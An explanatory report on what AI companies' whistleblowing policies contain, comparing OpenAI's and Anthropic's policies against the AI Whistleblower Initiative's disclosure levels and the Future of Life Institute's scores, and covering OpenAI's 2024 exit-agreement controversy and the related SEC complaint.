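# What an AI company's whistleblowing policy should contain, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative's criteria

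## The Right to Warn letter, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the company ratings

A company's whistleblowing policy sets out who may report a concern, through which channel, who investigates, and what protects the person who reports. Its covered persons are the people it allows to report and protects for doing so. Its material scope is the kinds of wrongdoing or danger they may report. Internal reports go to the company, and external reports go to a regulator, another authority or the public. Someone deciding whether to report usually cares most about the promise against retaliation. Retaliation is any harm done to a person for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity.

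Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but an employee of an AI company may see a serious danger that no law forbids. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal test shows that a user who gets round its safeguards could get it to plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under heavy pressure to compete with its rivals' newest models, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. After a disaster a prosecutor might find a charge that fits, but it is far from clear that the company has broken the law. If the company fired an employee for quietly telling a government agency, the employee might therefore have no remedy. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, California's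 general whistleblower statute was the most important protection for staff at the leading companies, and it covered only violations of law. Newer state laws also cover some catastrophic dangers.

A company can close part of this gap itself by promising to protect reports about lawful but dangerous conduct and about breaches of its safety framework (its published rules for testing and containing dangerous models).

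### The letter of June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter published in June, asked the companies for promises of this kind. Thirteen people signed it, including 11 current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the 11 had left the company and signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, four of them while still working there. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind and formerly at Anthropic. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

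It appeared a few weeks after the news that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign away their right to criticise the company or lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake by the account of Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The signatories' argument went wider than exit contracts, though. AI companies know things about their systems' capabilities and safeguards that nobody outside knows, and they had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else. That leaves employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account, while confidentiality agreements allow them to complain only to the company that may be at fault. The letter calls on companies to accept four principles:

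1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism, and will let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
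4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company because it covers the release of confidential material. The signatories say that nobody should release more than necessary, and that employees should first try an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, employees should stay free to go to the public. Bullock and Arnold also favour stronger protection, but they worry that an overly broad law would let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor. They think it sensible to protect warnings about danger only if the warnings go to government officials or to someone inside the company.

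### AIWI's campaign and its three levels

In July 2025, a year after the letter, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign with a more modest demand. "Publish Your Policies" asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral to publish the whistleblowing policies they said they already had. Karl Koch founded AIWI, a nonprofit hosted in Germany and formerly called OAISIS, which supports people who raise concerns about AI from inside the industry. The campaign had more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics.

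AIWI concentrates on internal systems because insiders tend to use them first. In *AI Companies*, it cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people who report securities violations. Three-quarters of recipients had first tried to raise the matter within their own organisation. These recipients work in a different field and their reports succeeded, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what an AI researcher would do. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved someone who had reported internally first. This does not mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation, and since most people start internally, most victims would come from that group anyway. The retaliation cases are still a reason to find out how an internal channel works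 before using it.

AIWI refers readers to three sets of voluntary guidance on what a good policy contains: the International Organization for Standardization's guideline on whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), the 2022 guidelines of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and the best-practice principles of the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It also points to tools for checking a policy against the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, a binding law that protects people who report breaches of EU law.

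In its public table, AIWI rates companies only on disclosure, using three levels. It does not assess the content of their policies against this guidance.

At Level 0, the company says it has a policy, and may add a general statement against retaliation and an email address or hotline. An outsider can't evaluate any part of the policy from this information.

Level 1 means that the company publishes the policy itself, including every version if the rules differ by country. AIWI expects the policy to define which people and which concerns it covers. It also wants the underlying documents to be public, since a rule protecting reports about a safety framework is hard to interpret without the framework. It looks for reporting channels, investigation procedures with deadlines and appeals, the departments responsible, guarantees of independence, and an explanation of the right to go to the authorities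 or the public. AIWI has since added an item that was missing from the list in its *AI Companies* in August 2025, a clear statement that the policy creates rights which individuals can enforce, and for whom. This matters most for reports about dangers that break no law, because if no statute protects such a report, the employee's case in court may depend on whether the company's promise is legally binding.

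Level 2 requires evidence that the system works. A company could publish how many reports it received and resolved, what it changed as a result, how many reporters alleged retaliation, and what share of them later left. It could survey reporters about their satisfaction, or staff about whether they know and trust the channel. AIWI also accepts regular reviews as evidence, ideally by an outside auditor, if the company publishes the improvements that followed. AIWI points out that a low number of reports is not necessarily good news, so the count should be read alongside the other figures.

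In July 2025 all six companies met Level 0, only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level 2. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. AIWI raised Anthropic's rating but called the publication partial because it does not cover other violations of law or misconduct, which Anthropic handles under unpublished policies. AIWI also praised Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems fair, although California had enacted whistleblower protections for AI workers less than three months earlier. AIWI's campaign table lists Anthropic as a "No" at Level 1 and does not reflect the December change.

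Since then, the two companies that had published their policies have revised them, and the other four have still not published theirs. OpenAI (2026) released a new version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. In its commentary on that version, AIWI named xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies yet to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, found no public policy from Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral. Meta summarises its policy in a public code of conduct but makes the full text available only to its personnel.

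In December 2025, Koch told Transformer for its article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately, and said he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies, but this is not evidence that either sent the letter.

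### Scores for content

The ratings of policy quality come from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, FLI scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items. It derived most of the items from ISO 37002, the ICC guidelines and the EU directive, and added some on AI, such as protection for reporting a breach of a safety framework. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, governance of the system, and AI-specific provisions. FLI gave a 0 where it had no information.

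The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had run its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* twice before, in July and November 2025. The overall averages were as follows.

| Company | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | not rated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
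| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In July 2025 FLI scored ISO 37002 itself the same way, and it got 8.35, presumably in part because a general standard contains little on the AI items. A perfect 10 is therefore not a realistic yardstick. The zeros also need careful reading, because either DeepSeek or Z.ai might have a policy that nobody outside has seen. FLI found no public policy at DeepSeek, and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing part of FLI's company survey.

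The order of the top three means very little. FLI's averages give the five groups equal weight, although one group has eight items and another has four. A plain mean of the 29 marks would put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a tenth of a point of each other, with Google slightly ahead.

Google has not published its whistleblowing policy, but it could still be rated because survey answers count as evidence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cites the company survey as its source for Google, and the published policies as its source for Anthropic and OpenAI. Google loses few marks by keeping its policy private, because only one of the 29 items is directly about whether covered persons can easily get hold of the policy. Google scored 2 on that item. FLI publishes the survey answers, so Google is on record as having given them, but outsiders cannot check them against the policy.

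In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind replied that nothing had changed since the previous year's round, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports. Google's average still rose from 4.9 to 5.6, so a shift of less than a point between editions may reflect FLI's marking as much as anything a company did.

### Paper and practice

One objection to focusing on documents predates AIWI's campaign. In the spring of 2024, in an online discussion of how Anthropic was carrying out its RSP, a commenter who wrote as a member of Anthropic's staff argued that releasing a PDF of the reporting policy would mean little. The commenter thought it mattered more whether the company upheld the policy and staff saw it as a real option, which the commenter said they did. Preparing the policy for release would also take time, and someone might seize on a misreading. Another participant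 agreed that a company could publish a decent policy and run a weak or fake system behind it, but still wanted to see the details. As a compromise, they suggested that an outside auditor read the policy and publish a verdict on it.

AIWI accepts that a company can have an excellent policy and still let managers ignore it, give investigations too few resources, or retaliate informally in ways the official protections don't cover. It calls transparency "necessary, though not sufficient" for robust protection. Taken literally, "necessary" is too strong, because a company could treat its whistleblowers well under a policy that no outsider has read. The claim is more defensible if it is about what outsiders can know. Without the text, a prospective employee cannot compare two companies' policies, and a critic cannot point out a missing deadline.

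OpenAI's revision of its whistleblowing policy is some evidence that outside criticism improves such policies. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 version and sent the company 13 recommendations. By AIWI's count, the new version at least partly addresses eight of them. But OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before the review arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the review caused.

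Publishing the text does not, however, answer the Anthropic commenter's question about practice. Outsiders need Level 2 data for that, and no AI company publishes any. All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored 0 for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems. Companies can release such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has come closest among the AI companies. Its December 2025 policy commits it to monitoring and to internal and external reviews, and it has informally shared some information on use of the channel in a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI noted that Anthropic would become the first AI company to reach Level 2 if it regularly published data on usage and outcomes.

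For now, outsiders have only partial evidence. In AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders, one respondent found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. People who answer a campaign group's survey are not a random sample, so the replies show that some insiders have this fear, but not how common it is. AIWI's *Publications* also lists a database, built with the group Blueprint for Free Speech, of 22 whistleblowing cases at frontier AI companies, 16 of them anonymous. Nobody can calculate a retaliation rate from those cases, because only the companies know how many reports ended well without becoming public.

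A dispute at OpenAI shows how little an outsider can settle from a published policy. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers deny this and say they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he heard that OpenAI had lost trust in him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch and his co-authors side with the researchers, and as the founder of AIWI he is hardly neutral. The dispute is about contacts with outside evaluators, not a report made through OpenAI's Raising Concerns channel, and the text of that policy doesn't show which account is true.

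## Who may report, about what, and who investigates

An internal report can only work if the policy covers both the person reporting and the subject of the report, and if someone suitable receives the report, investigates it and replies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers all of this in a single 13-page document. Anthropic publishes its rules in two places, the governance section of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), whose latest version took effect on 8 July, and a separate policy on reporting breaches of the RSP, which it revised in early 2026.

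The Future of Life Institute marked both companies on each step in July 2026. Several marks differ sharply from those in the November 2025 edition, and some do not match the texts.

| Item | Anthropic, Nov 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, Nov 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered persons | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Material scope | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Two-way anonymous channel | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
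| Channel run by an outside provider | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate channel for reports about executives | 7 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Impartial recipient | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Independent and expert investigators | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Covered persons

Contract staff help build and test AI companies' models, and outside evaluators see some models before release. Former employees may be the most willing to speak, because the company can no longer dismiss them. FLI looks for a policy that covers all current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders, along with anyone who helps a whistleblower.

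OpenAI's policy applies to "OpenAI Personnel", meaning employees, interns, agents, contract staff (its "extended workforce") and anyone else who provides services to the company. This definition omits former employees, who appear only in an appendix that protects them where EU law requires it. Someone who used to work for OpenAI in Dublin may therefore have protection that a former colleague in San Francisco lacks. OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys fit this reading. In 2025 it ticked only current employees and contractors as protected, and in 2026 it ticked every category on the list except former employees. The rise from 3 to 7 seems about right.

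In a footnote, OpenAI asks contract staff to report to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". This is reasonable for a quarrel between two contract workers, but it works badly if the concern is about the employer's own conduct, because the employer would then decide whether to tell its client.

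It is less clear whom Anthropic's policy covers. AIWI noted that the December 2025 version was written for employees and Board members but seemed to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel too. AIWI wanted Anthropic to clarify this and the position of contract staff. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic ticked every category, including former employees. But it also has an unpublished policy on other misconduct, and the survey answer doesn't show which policy protects whom.

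Coverage is least certain for outside evaluators at both companies. A paid evaluator provides services to OpenAI and so presumably counts as personnel. It is less clear whether the definition includes the UK AI Security Institute or METR, which OpenAI describes as having no financial ties to it. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a release, so an internal channel matters to them. The retaliation they have most reason to fear is losing access to the next model. OpenAI's ban on "any adverse action" against a reporter is broad enough to include that, but its examples are all about employment.

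Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists several ways for outsiders to report concerns: a form for security vulnerabilities, bug bounties, an email address for safety problems, and informal contact with researchers. These suit someone who has found a flaw in a model but are a poor fit for an evaluator who thinks Anthropic has broken its own rules.

### Material scope

OpenAI accepts two kinds of report. "Misconduct" covers breaches of law and company policy. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples, which need not be illegal, include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes, and weak safeguards against known risks.

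FLI gave this scope a 10. It is broad, but the boundary between the two categories is awkward, and it matters to reporters because OpenAI formally investigates only Misconduct. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as Misconduct, but an unintentional breach of the Preparedness Framework seems to be only an AI Safety Concern. The person reporting a breach will often not know whether it was intentional.

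OpenAI's survey answers also omit misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public from the concerns its policy explicitly covers, while Anthropic's and Meta's answers include them. This omission is serious because the company in Bullock and Arnold's example misdescribes its test results. A reporter could still argue that hiding a dangerous result creates a risk of harm and so falls under the general definition.

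Anthropic's published policy covers only noncompliance with the RSP, which deals with catastrophic risks. That scope is clear, but it changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Since the February rewrite, the RSP has included safety goals that Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Missing one of those is presumably not noncompliance, even if an employee is very worried about it. The early 2026 revision of the reporting policy helps a little by letting employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

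Anthropic's policy has a narrow scope, but the company promises to investigate every report of noncompliance promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document its findings. OpenAI makes no such promise about AI Safety Concerns.

### The two-way anonymous channel

Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, whose cases date from 1978 to 2020. They concluded that government whistleblower programmes work better if people can report anonymously and if the programmes have enough staff and money. The reasons seem to apply to companies too. AIWI reports that, according to at least one former insider, a company automatically told managers when someone took its training on internal whistleblowing, which might make employees there hesitate even to learn how the system works.

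Anonymity can make a report harder to investigate, because investigators can't go back to an unnamed reporter with questions. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. A two-way channel solves most of this problem. In a 2024 online discussion of Anthropic's RSP, a commenter writing as a member of Anthropic's staff described how the company's system worked. The reporter files on an outside platform, from a personal device if they like, and gets a random password. They can use it to log in later, add documents and exchange messages with the investigators.

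OpenAI's Integrity Line also allows two-way anonymous communication. The company says it can communicate with reporters through the line "while maintaining your anonymity", and that it has no access to metadata that would identify them. FLI nevertheless cut OpenAI's mark for this item from 10 to 0. Google and Meta also fell from 10 to 0, Google without reporting any change, so FLI probably marked this item more strictly. FLI's survey covers anonymity but not whether messages can go both ways, so a stricter marker might have found no evidence for Google or Meta. That can't justify the 0 for OpenAI, because its published text describes exactly what the item requires.

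### Lawyers, executives and the board

Company lawyers owe their duty to the company. If a researcher tells them that a release broke the safety framework, they may well press for a fix, because ignoring the problem could harm the company more later. But their duty conflicts with the reporter's interests once the report itself becomes a liability, because the same legal department may then have to limit the company's exposure or defend it against the reporter's claim of retaliation. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, says these lawyers also have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. The company may also claim attorney-client privilege over its discussions of the report, which could keep a reporter who sues from finding out who knew what. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI gives no assurance that it will not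 claim this privilege.

OpenAI has shifted the main responsibility for its system from Legal to Compliance, which manages the Integrity Line and tracks each concern. But staff may still report Misconduct to Legal, a team called Security Legal may lead an investigation, and OpenAI does not state whom Compliance reports to. AIWI considers Compliance's new role an important improvement, while FLI lowered OpenAI's mark for an impartial recipient from 6 to 3. That drop is hard to explain, since the new arrangement is better than the old one. A low mark is still defensible, because FLI asks for a recipient who is provably independent and ideally attached to the board.

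In the 2026 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that their whistleblowing functions can investigate senior management on their own authority. OpenAI's published procedure casts some doubt on its answer, because at the end of a Misconduct investigation the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but it doesn't explain who that manager would be if the report were about the chief executive.

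At Anthropic, reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The RSO also approves decisions to deploy models and interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, so someone who reports that a release breached the policy may be reporting to the person who approved the release. To address this conflict, Anthropic offers staff at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to the RSO.

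Under the December 2025 policy, reports about the RSO's own conduct go to Anthropic's President. The current RSP requires at least one recipient of such a report to be a Board member. Daniela Amodei holds both positions, so she alone can satisfy both rules. She is also a senior executive and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would give little reassurance to a reporter who wanted someone independent of management.

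OpenAI's staff have no direct route to the board. For serious Misconduct, OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee. For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance may escalate to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". The reporter cannot insist on any of these steps. Even escalation to the Safety Advisory Group might not settle the matter, because OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group. FLI recommends removing that power.

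FLI nevertheless gave OpenAI a score of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about executives. AIWI says the policy lacks one, and the policy's text supports AIWI. FLI may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer, which names a board member or committee among the possible recipients, but OpenAI gave the same answer in 2025 and got 5. Anthropic's score of 0 looks too harsh given its rule about the RSO, though that rule doesn't cover other executives.

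OpenAI's two doubtful marks, for the anonymous channel and the executive channel, are in the same group of items, so its overall average would still be 5.4 if FLI gave 10 for the first and 0 for the second.

Neither company gives reporters a dependable route to independent directors. Anthropic comes closer, because it commits to telling its board every quarter about reports of noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly. OpenAI's policy does not provide for regular reporting to its board.

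### Deadlines and appeals

Deadlines matter because a reporter who hears nothing cannot tell a slow investigation from a buried one. FLI's items cover whether a company acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. OpenAI scored 10 on both. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, "absent extenuating circumstances", to provide an update within 30 days. In cases of harassment, discrimination or retaliation, it may also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

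However, all of these commitments are in the part of the policy on Misconduct. For AI Safety Concerns, OpenAI says only that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has ended, and that the process "is not considered a formal investigation". The two marks of 10 are therefore fair for a report of fraud but much too high for a report of a dangerous model. AIWI also praises the timelines without mentioning this limit.

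Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but its RSP doesn't specify a number of days. FLI gave Anthropic 0 on both items. California requires monthly updates for some reports about catastrophic danger, regardless of company policy.

An appeal lets someone other than the first investigator correct a mistake. FLI gave OpenAI and Anthropic 0 for this. Google's 5 was the only mark above zero, and it is based on survey answers. OpenAI warns that not every safety concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction" and offers no further internal step, but the employee can still go to a government body without notifying OpenAI first. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its Board partly make up for the missing appeal, because the Board hears about rejected reports and could ask questions.

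### AIWI's reviews of OpenAI

AIWI reviewed the three-page 2024 policy with help from outside specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who convenes the group responsible for ISO 37002. It identified seven priority problems that it thought would deter well-informed staff. The 2026 text solves none of them completely.

| Problem in the 2024 policy | Position in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Legal controls the system | Compliance coordinates it, but its independence is unclear |
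| No independent oversight | Compliance may involve board committees |
| No monitoring or published results | No change |
| No commitment to keep reporters informed | Deadlines for Misconduct only |
| Doubtful legal enforceability | No change |
| Confusing scope and recipients | A separate AI safety category, with an unclear boundary |
| No confidentiality framework | Need-to-know rule for all; a consent rule in the EU only |

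Under the consent rule in the last row, OpenAI needs a reporter's explicit agreement before it reveals their identity to anyone beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. Staff elsewhere have only the general promise to share information on a need-to-know basis.

AIWI counts eight of its 13 recommendations as at least partly addressed, including three of the five it called critical. Those three concern the role of Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the deadlines. The count probably makes the new policy sound better than it is, because it includes partial fixes and the deadlines don't apply to safety concerns. AIWI also cautioned that the faults it found in the 2024 policy didn't show that OpenAI's system was weaker than its rivals', since no other company had published a policy to compare.

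AIWI called its January 2026 assessment preliminary and promised a full evaluation soon, after giving OpenAI a chance to comment. It was still promising the evaluation in June and appears not to have published it by early December. The in-depth review of Anthropic's policy that AIWI promised in December 2025 also seems not to have appeared.

### A contractor and a skipped test

Suppose a contractor employed through an agency learns that a team released a model without running a dangerous-capability test the company's rules required.

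At OpenAI, the contractor is a covered person. If OpenAI employees made the decision, the contractor can report directly to the Integrity Line. If the agency was supposed to run the test and no OpenAI employee was involved, the footnote directs the contractor to report to the agency first.

The contractor then has to describe the problem, but can't know whether the omission was deliberate. A deliberate omission is Misconduct, which leads to an investigation and a 30-day update, while an oversight is probably an AI Safety Concern, which leads to neither. It therefore makes sense to report suspected Misconduct and mention the safety concern as well. OpenAI invites reports from people who are unsure, and good faith requires only a reasonable belief that Misconduct may have occurred.

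If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it will ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information, which is different from asking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. If senior leaders had knowingly approved the release without the test, Compliance could conclude that the right people had been involved and close the matter. The contractor could not appeal, but could take the complaint to a regulator or to the California Attorney General's hotline.

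It is unclear whether Anthropic's published policy covers the contractor. The survey answer suggests that it does, but in the RSP, Anthropic promises a reporting process only for "staff". It is also unclear whether skipping the test is noncompliance. The RSP does not specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, so the contractor would have to connect the missing test to something Anthropic committed to do. If only an internal plan required the test, the complaint would fall under the unpublished policy.

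If the report qualifies, the contractor should probably take it to the other executive, because the RSO may have approved the release. Anthropic would then have to investigate, though without a fixed deadline. Its Board would hear about the report in the next quarterly update, even if the investigation found no breach.

At both companies the contractor could stay anonymous on the system, but this might not protect them much. If only four people knew the team had skipped the test, a manager could guess who reported it.

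## Protection from gag clauses and retaliation

A whistleblowing policy has to protect reporters even after a manager has guessed who they are. It must rule out punishment at work, such as dismissal or demotion, and punishment through a contract, such as suing them or cancelling their shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which protects confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. The ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

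In an ordinary severance deal, the company offers extra money in return for silence, and an employee who would rather speak can turn it down. OpenAI's staff instead stood to lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned through their work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to Time. He later wrote that the equity at stake was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say. The agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing confidential information.

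The day after Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. In the post, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the clause should not have been in the documents, and that he "did not know this was happening".

Days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Gizmodo noted that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk. Altman's signature shows that he approved the company's power to take equity, but not that he knew staff were using it as a threat.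 In April 2025 Fortune reported on a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov alleged that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the language from its exit papers and released most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the exception, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

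The dispute then moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In June one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair asking for an investigation. Their case went beyond exit papers to OpenAI's employment agreements in general. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

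- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers relied partly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded. The newspaper could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

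In a letter to Altman, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, and how many times since 2023 employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities (Grassley, 2024). A rule requiring the company's consent can do harm even if the company never refuses, because employees who request it reveal that they are about to report.

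### What a policy should say about contracts

Each of these terms suggests a clause that a policy should contain.

| Term in the exit papers or the complaint | What the policy should say |
|---|---|
| No exception for reports to the SEC | No agreement, past or future, limits reports to a public authority |
| Company consent before disclosure | Staff need no permission and need not give notice |
| Loss of vested equity | The company will not cancel vested equity, or block its sale, because someone spoke or refused to sign |
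| Secrecy about the agreement | Anyone may reveal that a gag clause exists and what it says |
| Waiver of awards | Staff keep any whistleblower award |

The wording about blocking a sale matters at a private company because its shares have no open market. A promise not to cancel someone's equity is worth much less if the company can stop them from ever selling it.

OpenAI's 2026 policy solves the consent problem by telling staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without notifying the company in advance. It counts Congress as an authority, along with regulators and law enforcement. The policy does not specifically address non-disparagement agreements, equity, secret contract terms or awards. Its ban on "any adverse action" ought to cover cancelling the equity of someone who reports a concern. But it protects former employees only where EU law requires it,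 and they were the people under threat in 2024.

In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports inside the company or to regulators. It also said it has no non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements with current or former employees. A mutual agreement prevents the employee from criticising OpenAI's safety record in public, although it also stops the company from criticising the employee, which may be worth having after a bitter departure.

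Anthropic has promised more on public criticism. It renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised that any non-disparagement clause it did offer would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. FLI gave Anthropic 9 and OpenAI 7 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic deserves the higher score, but 7 is too high for OpenAI, which tells staff they may go to the authorities but doesn't mention the agreements that might make them doubt it.

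Putting the exception in the contract too would be safer. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its exit terms didn't change the law, so any AI company could still propose similar terms. A court might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but someone who has to win a lawsuit to establish their right to speak may stay silent. A clear exception in the signed contract makes the threat of a lawsuit less credible.

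Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, over her critical memoir, *Careless People*. It claimed that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said that he too was unable to promote the book.

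The case bears on Meta's AI staff because FLI gave Meta 0 for exceptions to gag clauses, although Meta can reply that she agreed to these terms, and the memoir is not a report about AI safety. FLI also recorded that the US labour regulator had found earlier Meta confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses unlawfully broad. It judged that Meta's whistleblowing scores were reasonable on paper but that the company's enforcement of the agreement undermined them.

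### What a guarantee against retaliation needs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each averaged between 6 and 8 on FLI's July 2026 items for protection and scored higher on those than on investigations.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to gag clauses | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
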